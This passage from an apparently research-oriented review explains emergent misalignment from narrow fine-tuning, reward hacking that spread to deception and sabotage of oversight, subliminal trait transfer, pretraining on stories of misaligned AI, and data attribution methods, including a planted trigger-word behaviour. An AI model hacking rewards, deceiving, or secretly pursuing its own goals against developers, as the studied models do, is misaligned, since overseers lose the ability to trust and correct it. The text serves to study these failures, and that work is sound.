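The effect also occurs when the training data contain no code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers in the same subjects did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. Harmless training examples can also cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anders Woodruff in which training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had a similar result.

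The effect of training on insecure code depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models, using two seeds for each. Only the two largest instruction-following models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.99 on a ten-point scale with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but this may hold only for insecure code, since Wang and colleagues cite another group's experiments in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

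The result from the teaching control did not replicate in every model either. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, where the request for that code was innocent. These rates are low, but there is no sign that the innocent request reduced misalignment in this model.

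### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the controls with GPT-4.1, using seven seeds for each dataset. Models trained on the teaching dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the note. So the insecure code affected GPT-4.1 even when the requests for it stated a legitimate purpose, but the effect appeared mainly in situations that resembled training. GPT-4o's rate with the note was only 0.3%, which fits the original interpretation better.

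Mixing in harmless data had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. Even the model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the prompt included an instruction to write the answer inside a piece of code, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate under that instruction was still 22.3%. The answers concerned topics such as making money or choosing dinner guests, so the misalignment was as broad as before when the prompt contained a cue from the training data.

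The projection rule from the maze experiments gives a simple picture of how this could happen. Suppose a model's score for a misaligned answer is a general value, plus a code value if the question looks like a programming task. Both values start at 0, and fitting the insecure code requires a total of 2. Harmless conversation requires a general value of 0. The closest solutions are:

| Training | General value | Code value | Score on an ordinary question | Score on a code-like question |
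|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both together | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Insecure code, then conversation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training on insecure code alone raises both scores, but raises the score for code-like questions more. This matches Betley and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks. Training on harmless conversation removes the tendency from ordinary questions because it covers only those questions. When this training comes second, some of the earlier learning survives, as early goals did in the maze agents. Very little survived in GPT-4o, where the rate of misaligned answers with the code cue was 0.41% after 10,000 examples of harmless conversation.

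This picture is too simple to predict such rates, and the results for some questions contradict it. When GPT-4o was offered one wish in a prompt containing the cue, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code in the training data and fell at higher shares. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check that this was not due to chance.

The measured effect of training data therefore depends on which situations are tested. Someone who used ordinary questions to compare a model trained on the 90% mixture with one trained only on conversation would conclude that the insecure code had almost no effect.

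### Rewarding bad answers and permitting them

In reinforcement learning, misalignment can spread without any recorded examples of bad conduct. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code. The model wrote all the answers itself and received only a score for each, but it became broadly misaligned too. Because a score carries much less information than thousands of written answers, Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something already present in the model. This would be a case of elicitation, as in the random-reward experiments. However, the models became less coherent during training, and the researchers report results from the last checkpoint before incoherence passed a set limit.

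Rewarding inaccurate advice is artificial, but reward hacking can happen by accident. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming problems scored 0% for misalignment on their main test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), a study of the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the effects of training spread more widely. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that had learned reward hacking also became misaligned in other ways. Further training on human preferences, using chat-like prompts, reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. These agent tests come closer to measuring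 action preferences than questions about dinner guests do.

The researchers then told the model during training that hacking was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. This reduced the spread to other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and MacDiarmid and colleagues say Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. They propose that pretraining had linked hacking with misconduct in general, and that permission breaks the link. As with the teaching dataset, the researchers changed the described situation but rewarded the same behaviour.

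The tests did not include the permission, so they may have missed misalignment that depended on it. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such misalignment in models fine-tuned to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made the false answers part of the task. When the test also included the instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data was associated with a fall in misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%, although a version with the reasoning stripped out already reached 6.3%.

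Inoculation may have worked well in Claude's training because that training used the model's own answers and written reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues also added the permission to recorded episodes afterwards and fine-tuned on the result, but this did not prevent the spread. An instruction that excuses an action can therefore have a different effect depending on whether the model acted under that instruction or only imitates a record that includes it.

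### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a preference can also pass from one model to another through data that look unrelated to it, unlike the insecure code or the bad advice, whose faults a reader could see. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it with open models. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as wolves, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than these numbers. A "student" model then trains on 10,000 of the lists, without the instruction, and answers questions about its favourite animal. In the paper's best case with Qwen's standard instructions, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

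The transfer requires teacher and student to share a base model, according to the research summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers in the lists destroys the effect. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to the few places where teachers with different traits would write different text. Leaving those places out of the training loss removed most of it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that the difference between instructing a teacher to prefer owls and giving it neutral instructions was similarly concentrated, with five text fragments per sequence accounting for about 67% of it.

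A small example shows how training on numbers could transfer a preference. Suppose a model's score for naming wolves is a weight u, and its score for writing a 7 at some point in a list is u + v. The instruction to love wolves acts like raising u from 0 to 1, so the teacher's score for the 7 also rises to 1. If a student starts with both weights at 0 and must match that score, the projection rule gives u = v = 0.5 as the closest solution. The student now names wolves more often, although it was trained only on numbers. In a different base model, the score for the 7 might depend on two other weights, so copying the teacher's numbers would leave u unchanged.

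The example also suggests why the effect is fragile. If nine weights besides u contributed to the score for the 7, matching the teacher would raise u by only 0.1. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when LoRA trained an intermediate number of added weights and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. Transfer also depended on context, since the student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed its standard opening instructions. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which may go too far, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

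The student may not acquire a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that tests of this kind cannot distinguish liking wolves from being more likely to mention them. Asking the student to name its least favourite animal would be a simple check.

The meaning of the data cannot explain what the student learns, because lists from a teacher that loves wolves and lists from one that loves eagles mean the same thing to a reader but have different effects. In the insecure-code experiments, by contrast, changing the meaning of the request did alter the result. Both cases fit the view that a dataset's effect depends on which internal changes help a particular model fit the data. Meaning matters when the model represents it in a way that affects how well the model predicts the data. Other regularities can matter just as much, including ones that only a model closely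 related to the teacher would pick up.

### Pretraining text about AI

If language models learn from descriptions of behavior as well as examples of it, stories about dangerous AI might make a model more likely to choose dangerous actions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They varied the text about AI and kept the rest of the training as similar as they could.

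One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories. In one set of documents, AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well. The researchers then described scenarios to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between two actions. In one scenario, the assistant could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly to follow its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

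| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the last two models is the most informative. Both were trained on similar amounts of synthetic text about the same kinds of scenario, so the main difference was which action the AI in the text took. That difference changed the models' choices by 42 percentage points in the scenarios the text covered and 34 in the others. The change in the other scenarios makes it unlikely that the models had only memorised answers. Adding documents about misaligned AI had much less effect, with an increase of 6 points in the covered scenarios and none in the others.

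Each row describes a single model, because one training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. The published error bars cover variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, but not variation between seeds. An effect of 34 points probably exceeds the variation between seeds, but an effect of 6 might not. The models also gave their choices as written answers rather than taking actions with real tools.

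Part of the effect remained after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI. The model whose pretraining included text about misaligned AI was more misaligned than the ordinary one before fine-tuning but less misaligned afterwards, so the direction of a pretraining effect can depend on later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

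### Three explanations for the spread

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's persona, the kind of character whose words it produces. Pretraining text contains many characters, some of them villains. When a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, making a villainous character more active would lower the training loss by making that advice more probable, but it would also change the model's answers on other subjects.

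Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad advice, then directly changed the activity of the top 1,000. One of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models and traces the features to web text about villains and domination.

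Like moving the pill in the grass and sand maze, these interventions show what the trained model's answers depend on, but not how training changed those answers. Nadaf came closer to showing this by intervening during training. He had a model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful. He then used the differences in the model's internal activity to define a "persona subspace", a small set of directions in that activity. After normal fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. Removing activity in the persona subspace throughout training reduced this to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference.

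This is the strongest causal evidence for the persona explanation. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the model might have stayed aligned only because it could not learn from the bad examples. The result has also been shown in only one model so far.

A second explanation is that training favours a broad change because it is more stable and more efficient than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports both advantages for the general solution, although it finds that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task. In the example with general and code values, the broad change is more efficient because changing each value by 1 gives a sum of squares of 2, whereas changing only the code value by 2 gives 4. This explanation is compatible with the first, since a persona could be what allows a small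 change to have a broad effect.

Li and colleagues propose instead that misalignment spreads to questions the original model represents in a similar way to the training data. They recorded models' internal activity before fine-tuning and measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures are based on averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the network layer that gave the best correlation, so they overstate how well distance would predict a single answer. Distance also did not predict how answers changed when the researchers reworded a question.

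The study's most direct evidence about data comes from changing the format of the training examples while trying to preserve their content. The researchers rewrote medical advice and aesthetic tastes as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice. The programming versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. A persona explanation would also have to assume that a villain is easier to recognise in advice than in code.

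Li and colleagues also tested the persona explanation by instructing unmodified models to act evil. If fine-tuning only switched on an evil character, the instructed models should show the same pattern as the fine-tuned ones. In two of four models, a question's distance from the training data predicted harmfulness much better after fine-tuning than after the instruction. In a third, Gemma, the correlation was −0.84 after fine-tuning but 0.69 after the instruction, so the instructed model was more harmful on questions farther from the training data. In the fourth, OLMo, the correlations were nearly equal, at −0.65 and −0.66. Li and colleagues also found that no single internal direction accounts for the effect in every case. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing a direction associated with misalignment in that model lowered the rate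 to 1.3%. Removing instead the direction found in another OLMo model, trained on insecure code, raised the medical model's rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

This is good evidence against a single evil persona that behaves the same way everywhere. It is weaker evidence against personas that depend on context, which Dubiński and colleagues suggest as an interpretation of their results. A model might take on a harmful character mainly when a question resembles its training data, and the question's distance from that data would then predict when this happens.

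The timing of the change is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the persona explanation. If adopting a villainous character were the easiest way to learn to write insecure code, misalignment should appear as the model learns the task. Schreiber and Goldstein found that on average models had completed 93% of their progress on the task before misalignment became detectable. But Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code already made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable, slightly more than a step on the teaching version did. The shift may therefore begin early and become visible in the model's answers only later. Such an early shift is not specific to bad data, since a step on harmless conversation had a larger effect in the same measurements than one on insecure code.

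An experimenter could use the teaching dataset to test the persona and similarity explanations against each other. If its requests are about as similar to the test questions as the ordinary requests are, the similarity explanation predicts about as much misalignment from both datasets, while the persona explanation predicts less from the teaching dataset because its purpose is innocent. If the teaching requests are much less similar to the test questions, both explanations predict the original result, so the experimenter would need to rewrite the requests until both sets were equally similar to the test questions.

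## Estimating the effect of data without retraining

An experimenter could measure how much each of the 6,000 insecure programming answers contributed to GPT-4o's misalignment by leaving out one answer at a time and fine-tuning again. With ten seeds for each answer, this would take 60,000 fine-tuning runs. Data attribution methods instead estimate each example's contribution, usually from a single trained model.

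### The influence function

One such estimate, the influence function, comes from statistics. It approximates how much a measured preference m would change if one of the n training examples were missing.

Let L_k be the loss on example k, and let L be the average loss over all n examples. Suppose that training finds the weights w at which L is lowest. At that point, changing any single weight slightly makes no difference to L, so

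∇L(w) = 0

The symbol ∇, called the gradient, stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight.

Now subtract ε times the loss on example k from the average. At ε = 0 the example counts fully, and at ε = 1/n it is gone, because each example makes up 1/n of the average. The lowest point moves to new weights w(ε), where

∇L(w(ε)) − ε∇L_k(w(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

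H · dw/dε − ∇L_k = 0, so dw/dε = H⁻¹∇L_k

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope of L changes as each weight moves. Going from ε = 0 to ε = 1/n therefore moves the weights by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L_k, and the preference changes by about

(1/n) · ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_k

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Training on example k pushes the weights in the direction that lowers its loss, so removing the example leaves a net push in the opposite direction, ∇L_k. H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the loss on the other examples curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. ∇m gives the rate at which the preference rises with each weight, and transposing it makes the product a single number.

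The demonstrator who went left seven times out of ten provides a check. Let the imitator have a single weight, the log-odds of going left, so that it goes left with probability p = 0.7. The loss on a left turn has a slope of −(1 − p), or −0.3. The slope of p is p(1 − p), or 0.21, and H happens to equal 0.21 as well. Removing one left turn should therefore change p by

(1/10) × 0.21 × (1/0.21) × (−0.3) = −0.03

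Retraining on the remaining six left turns and three right turns gives p = 0.667, a change of −0.033. For removing a right turn instead, the estimated change is +0.07 and the true change is +0.078. Each right turn affects p more than each left turn because there are fewer right turns.

The estimate gets worse as the change gets larger. The formula gives a drop in p of 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 for removing five left turns, which leaves p at 0.55, so the imitator would still prefer left. Retraining without those turns lowers p to 0.4, and the preference reverses. The formula extrapolates linearly from the original dataset, but the true effect of removing each left turn grows as fewer remain.

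### Adding up gradient similarities

A method from 2020 called TracIn follows the training run instead of asking where its end point would move. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, derive it from a single update. If the learning rate is η, an update on example k moves the weights by −η∇L_k and so changes the preference by about −η∇m · ∇L_k. The dot means multiplying the two lists of slopes weight by weight and adding up the results. TracIn sums this quantity over the updates that used the example:

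score of example k = −Σ η ∇m · ∇L_k

A positive score means learning from the example increased the preference. Researchers often calculate the sum at only a few checkpoints to save computation.

TracIn needs no Hessian and does not assume that training reached a minimum, but it does not account for how later training would have made up for a missing example. Once the imitator at the junction has settled at p = 0.7, each update on all ten records adds 0.063η to the score of every left turn and subtracts 0.147η from the score of every right turn. These amounts cancel across the ten records, so the policy does not change. But the scores keep growing in magnitude as training continues, while the true effect of removing a left turn stays at about three percentage points. TracIn scores may still rank examples usefully, but their size does not predict the result of retraining.

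### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the average loss has one lowest point, that training finds it, that H has an inverse, and that removing the example is a small change. Only the last assumption usually holds for a neural network trained on a large dataset. Networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The loss is flat in many directions, so H has no inverse. H is also too large to store. For the maze agents' 4.8 million weights, it would have about 23 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it.

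Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, offer a reason why the formula may work anyway. They start from unrolled differentiation, a more expensive method that tracks how sensitive the weights are to example k after every update. Call this sensitivity r. If every update uses the whole dataset, the rule is

new r = (I − ηH)r + η∇L_k

The identity matrix I leaves r as it is, the term −ηHr is the correction from the rest of the data, and η∇L_k is the effect of giving the example less weight in this update. When r stops changing, the last two terms cancel, so Hr = ∇L_k and r = H⁻¹∇L_k. This is the same sensitivity as in the influence function, but this derivation follows training step by step and doesn't assume that the loss has a single minimum.

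Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for updates on random batches. They assume that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and that training approaches a local minimum quickly enough, and they allow a leftover part of r in the flat directions. In a small network that predicted concrete strength, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 90% late in training, and the leftover part barely affected the predictions. This supports using influence functions for small networks after long training, but a language model that sees each fine-tuning example once or twice is much further from meeting the proof's conditions.

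### Scores that change with the seed

Both methods start from one training run, but a data effect is an average over many runs, and an example's score can vary a lot between them. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the data by swapping two images of the same digit. One of these images got a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when the network saw it later. Influence functions, TracIn and a third method, TRAK, each picked out sets of influential examples that overlapped little from one shuffle to the next.

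Two things could cause this. The estimates may be poor, or the example may really have mattered more in one run than in the other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should therefore predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of results across seeds. They suggest several ways to compare the distributions before and after:

- the change in the mean, which corresponds to the data effect
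- the change in the variance
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results in one distribution would have to move to reproduce the other.

These measures can identify different examples as the most influential. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one example changed the average prediction most, but removing a different one changed the distribution of predictions most. Removing the second example moved the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. The ten agents that split evenly between L and R are an extreme case of such variation.

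Earlier researchers concluded that influence functions fail for deep networks, because the functions did not predict the effect of removing one example and retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that the results of this test are mostly noise. If removing an example lowers a preference by 0.1 percentage points and the standard deviation between seeds is 10 points, detecting the effect would take about 157,000 training runs per arm, by the same formula that gave 7 for a 15-point gap. A poor match with a handful of retrained models is therefore weak evidence against an estimate. Researchers also cannot check most single-example estimates directly, so they usually test estimates for larger groups of examples.

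#### Influence as a statistical test

Panda and colleagues point out that average effects are not enough to determine which of two examples is more influential. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so the average effects are equal. Someone who plans to retrain once would benefit more reliably from removing the first, while someone who plans to train many models and keep the best would do better to remove the second.

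In this approach, the influence of a training example measures how easily an observer could tell models trained with it from models trained without it. The observer can mistake a model trained with the example for one trained without it, or the reverse. If the best test makes the first error 5% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the two groups are as far apart as two bell curves whose centres differ by about 2.5 standard deviations, so the influence is about 2.5. A central-limit argument justifies using bell curves for training runs with many similar updates.

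The f-INE algorithm avoids training hundreds of models by collecting gradient similarities throughout one training run. At each stage, it compares a batch that includes the example with a batch that does not, and it subtracts signals from a second model, trained alongside the first, to reduce shared trends. Both batches are tested on models that learned from the full dataset, so f-INE never tests a model trained without the example. It uses variation between stages of one run as a substitute for variation between separate runs.

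To test f-INE on a language model, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning set, and did the same for abortion. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on these sets made its answers about both subjects more negative. In the Biden case, the 20% of examples with the highest f-INE scores included more than 60% of the slanted ones. The figure was 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, and would be about 20% for a random ranking. Across three training runs, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than LESS's, relative to their size.

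One slanted answer was a short story in which Biden remembers his childhood. Its average gradient similarity hardly differed from that of batches without it, so its LESS score was 0.04. The difference was much larger at a few stages of training, and its f-INE score was 2.64. The experiment is good evidence that spread contains information that an average loses. But it tested whether a score could find planted examples, which is easier than predicting how the model's opinions would change without them.

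### Reweighting and rewriting influential examples

If influence scores identify the causes of a behaviour, changing high-scoring examples should affect it more than changing random ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise.

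Luo and colleagues used influence functions to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on abstention. One example at the helpful end was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the recorded response declined to give. One at the harmful end was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar, which the response answered vaguely but confidently. They then changed 2.5% of the dataset, chosen from one end of the ranking or at random, and retrained with the data in the same order. In some runs they counted the selected examples twice, and in others they deleted them. In a third group, they kept the instructions but rewrote the responses either to decline to answer or to answer when they should have declined.

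Counting examples twice and deleting them correspond most closely to what the influence function estimates, but neither had a reliable effect. The models' abstention rates moved inconsistently during training, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other changes to the examples' weights did not help. Rewriting examples had much larger and more lasting effects in both directions, and it worked better on influential examples than on random ones. The researchers saw the same contrast for refusals of unsafe requests.

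They conclude that reweighting influential examples does not use their full potential to change the model's behavior. This is a reasonable conclusion about where to intervene, but it does not show that the original examples caused the model to abstain. A rewritten response is new training data that teaches abstention directly. The ranking may simply find instructions that resemble unanswerable questions, which would be a good place to teach a model to decline them. The influence formula does not predict the effect of rewriting, because ∇L_k is the gradient for the original response and a new response has a different gradient.

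Deletion may have had a weak effect because the remaining 97.5% of the data contains other examples that teach the same behaviour, as with the drivers Anna and Ben. Redundancy would explain effects close to zero but not effects in the wrong direction. Effects in the wrong direction suggest that the estimates were poor, or that differences between runs were larger than the effects. In either case, the result is discouraging for a developer who wants to filter training data by influence.

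### When one rollout changes the next

In reinforcement learning, leaving out a rollout would change both the agent's updates and its later experience. Exact replay of the driving log measured only the effect through updates. Ideally, an attribution method for online learning, in which the agent gathers its own data, would estimate both effects.

#### Removing clusters of recordings

Deshmukh and colleagues avoided the effect on later experience in 2023 by working with offline agents. Retraining without each recording in turn would have been expensive, so they grouped similar recordings and removed one group at a time. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, describe the procedure and report an attempt to reproduce it:

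1. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups recordings with similar lists.
2. For each cluster, a new agent trains on all the recordings outside it.
3. If the new agent chooses a different action from the original agent in some situation, the missing cluster becomes a candidate explanation for the original choice.

In one small grid, 60 recordings formed ten clusters. At one square, the original agent moved right, but an agent retrained without one cluster of eight recordings valued all four moves equally. Some of those eight recordings include no positions near the square, so a search of the log for the most similar situations would have missed them. This fits how value estimates work, since a move's value depends on rewards that may come much later.

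The grid results reproduced well, but those from more complex tasks did not. Removing clusters lowered the estimated value of the starting position in the grid and in the games Seaquest and Breakout, but not in Q*Bert or HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The clusters corresponded to recognisable behaviours, such as falling into lava, only in the grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to write most of the code themselves, and some of the failures may come from differences in settings.

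They also repeated a study in which people guessed which recordings explained an action. The 20 participants chose from four recordings, two of which came from the responsible cluster. About 72.5% of their answers named one of those two, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Like other removal methods, this one can overlook clusters that duplicate each other's effect. Comparing the effect of removing each cluster with that of removing a random set of recordings of the same size would make the results easier to interpret, especially where the original agent's best actions were nearly tied.

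#### Attribution within one round

Hu and colleagues developed a method for agents that gather their own experience and are trained with PPO, the algorithm that Brown and Young used. In each round of PPO, the agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates its weights several times on that batch, and then discards it. Because the data are fixed within a round, Hu and colleagues apply TracIn to one round at a time.

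These methods score each record (a situation, the action taken and what followed) by its estimated effect on one of two targets. The first is log π(a|s), the log-probability of a chosen action a in a chosen situation s, so the score directly estimates how the record changed an action preference. The second is a stand-in for the agent's total reward.

In a driving simulator, they used the first target to trace how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the records that most strengthened this choice were those in which slowing down had turned out better than expected, or another action had turned out worse, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records also came from similar situations, with a car close ahead. By the end, most scores were near zero and the pattern was lost in noise. So the agent seems to have first learned a general tendency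 to slow down and only later linked it to having a car close ahead. The evidence is correlational, because nobody removed the early records to see whether the preference would form more slowly.

Hu and colleagues removed records in their tests of the second target. Records with harmful scores often had wrong estimates of how good an action had been, such as a bad move that appeared better than average. Dropping some of the harmful records in each round let agents match the results of normal training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while dropping records at random made training worse. This comparison shows that the scores help identify which records hurt learning. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because they don't measure how a record affects later rounds.

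#### Following effects into later rounds

The long-term effect of a record can be the opposite of its immediate effect. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked single records from a simulated moon lander over several rounds. Some records that steadied the lander looked harmful within their own round but improved the final policy. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

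Liu and colleagues define a record's true effect as the change in the final policy if one update had left the record out and training had then continued, with new experience gathered by the altered policy. Their estimate, RL-IF, extends unrolled differentiation to this case. If Δ is the change in the weights so far, then after each update in a later round

new Δ = (I − ηH)Δ + BΔ₀

The first term carries the change through the update, as before. In the second term, Δ₀ is the change in the weights at the start of the round, when the agent gathered its experience, and B converts it into a change in the experience and hence in the update. B is based on the probability of each action, which changes smoothly with the weights, because the agent picks its actions at random and a random pick can't be differentiated.

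To test the estimate, Liu and colleagues removed subsets of records from the first of two consecutive rounds of training, retrained with fresh experience, and ranked the subsets by the effect of removing them. The table gives the correlation between this ranking and the predicted one for two simulated walking robots, where 1 would be perfect:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
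| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, updates only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, updates and new experience | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but its correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranking. Random differences between retrained agents may be part of the reason the correlation is low.

The bottom two rows are nearly identical, and Liu and colleagues conclude that changes in later experience usually matter much less than changes carried through the updates. They also prove that the gap between the two versions grows slowly with the number of rounds, but the proof assumes a learning rate that shrinks from round to round. The experiment is weak support for such a general claim because, with only two rounds, a changed policy has a single chance to gather different experience. In practice, RL-IF also approximates B from the probability of each action in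 a given situation. This leaves out changes in which situations the agent reaches, so the method could estimate the effect of later experience as small when it is not. A single early experience can matter a great deal, as it did for the agents that never retried the better of two actions after one bad result.

Liu and colleagues built a filter called RINSE on the version that takes less computation and leaves out the effect through new experience. RINSE trains for up to five rounds, scores all the records, removes the most harmful ones, and trains again from the same starting point. On six standard tasks, it needed 42.8% less experience on average to match normal training, and it reached a higher peak reward than Hu and colleagues' filter on all six. The largest gain was on the Ant robot, where the peak reward was 1,643, compared with 862 for the older filter and 734 without filtering. The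 extra computation made RINSE slower than normal training on two of the six tasks.

If training improves after records are removed based on their scores, that is evidence that the scores are right on average, since removing the wrong records would not help. It doesn't show that any individual score is right. A filter that removes thousands of records can succeed even if many of its choices are mistakes, but someone who wants to know which rollout taught an agent to turn left needs that rollout's score to be correct.

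### Testing attribution on a planted behaviour

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a behaviour whose cause was known in advance. The tool for this, BehaviorTrace, trains Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contains another nonsense word, "frobnitz". Ten written examples first introduce the association. The model then trains for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a random half of its responses are eligible for a large bonus if they contain "QZXBT". An attribution method should identify the responses that received the bonus.

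To confirm that these responses caused the habit, Nautiyal relied on retraining in a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus was available throughout training. The twenty test prompts contained "frobnitz" but did not ask for "QZXBT". Removing the responsible rollouts lowered the share of replies with "QZXBT" by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change it on any seed. This is a clear data effect with the right control, but 0.15 is only three replies out of twenty, and Nautiyal did these runs before introducing checks that each run had started afresh. On the first seed, about 65% of replies still showed the habit after the removal, because the ten written examples had already taught it.

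#### Ranking by the size of the update

Nautiyal first gave each training step a score based on its gradient, and shared that score among all the rollouts in the step. Each method then selected as many rollouts as had received the bonus. The table shows the share of selected rollouts that really had:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the habit (cosine) | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
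| TRAK-style method | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The three targeted methods made more than four times as many correct selections as chance would give. But ranking steps by gradient size, which uses no information about "QZXBT", beat all three on two of the three seeds.

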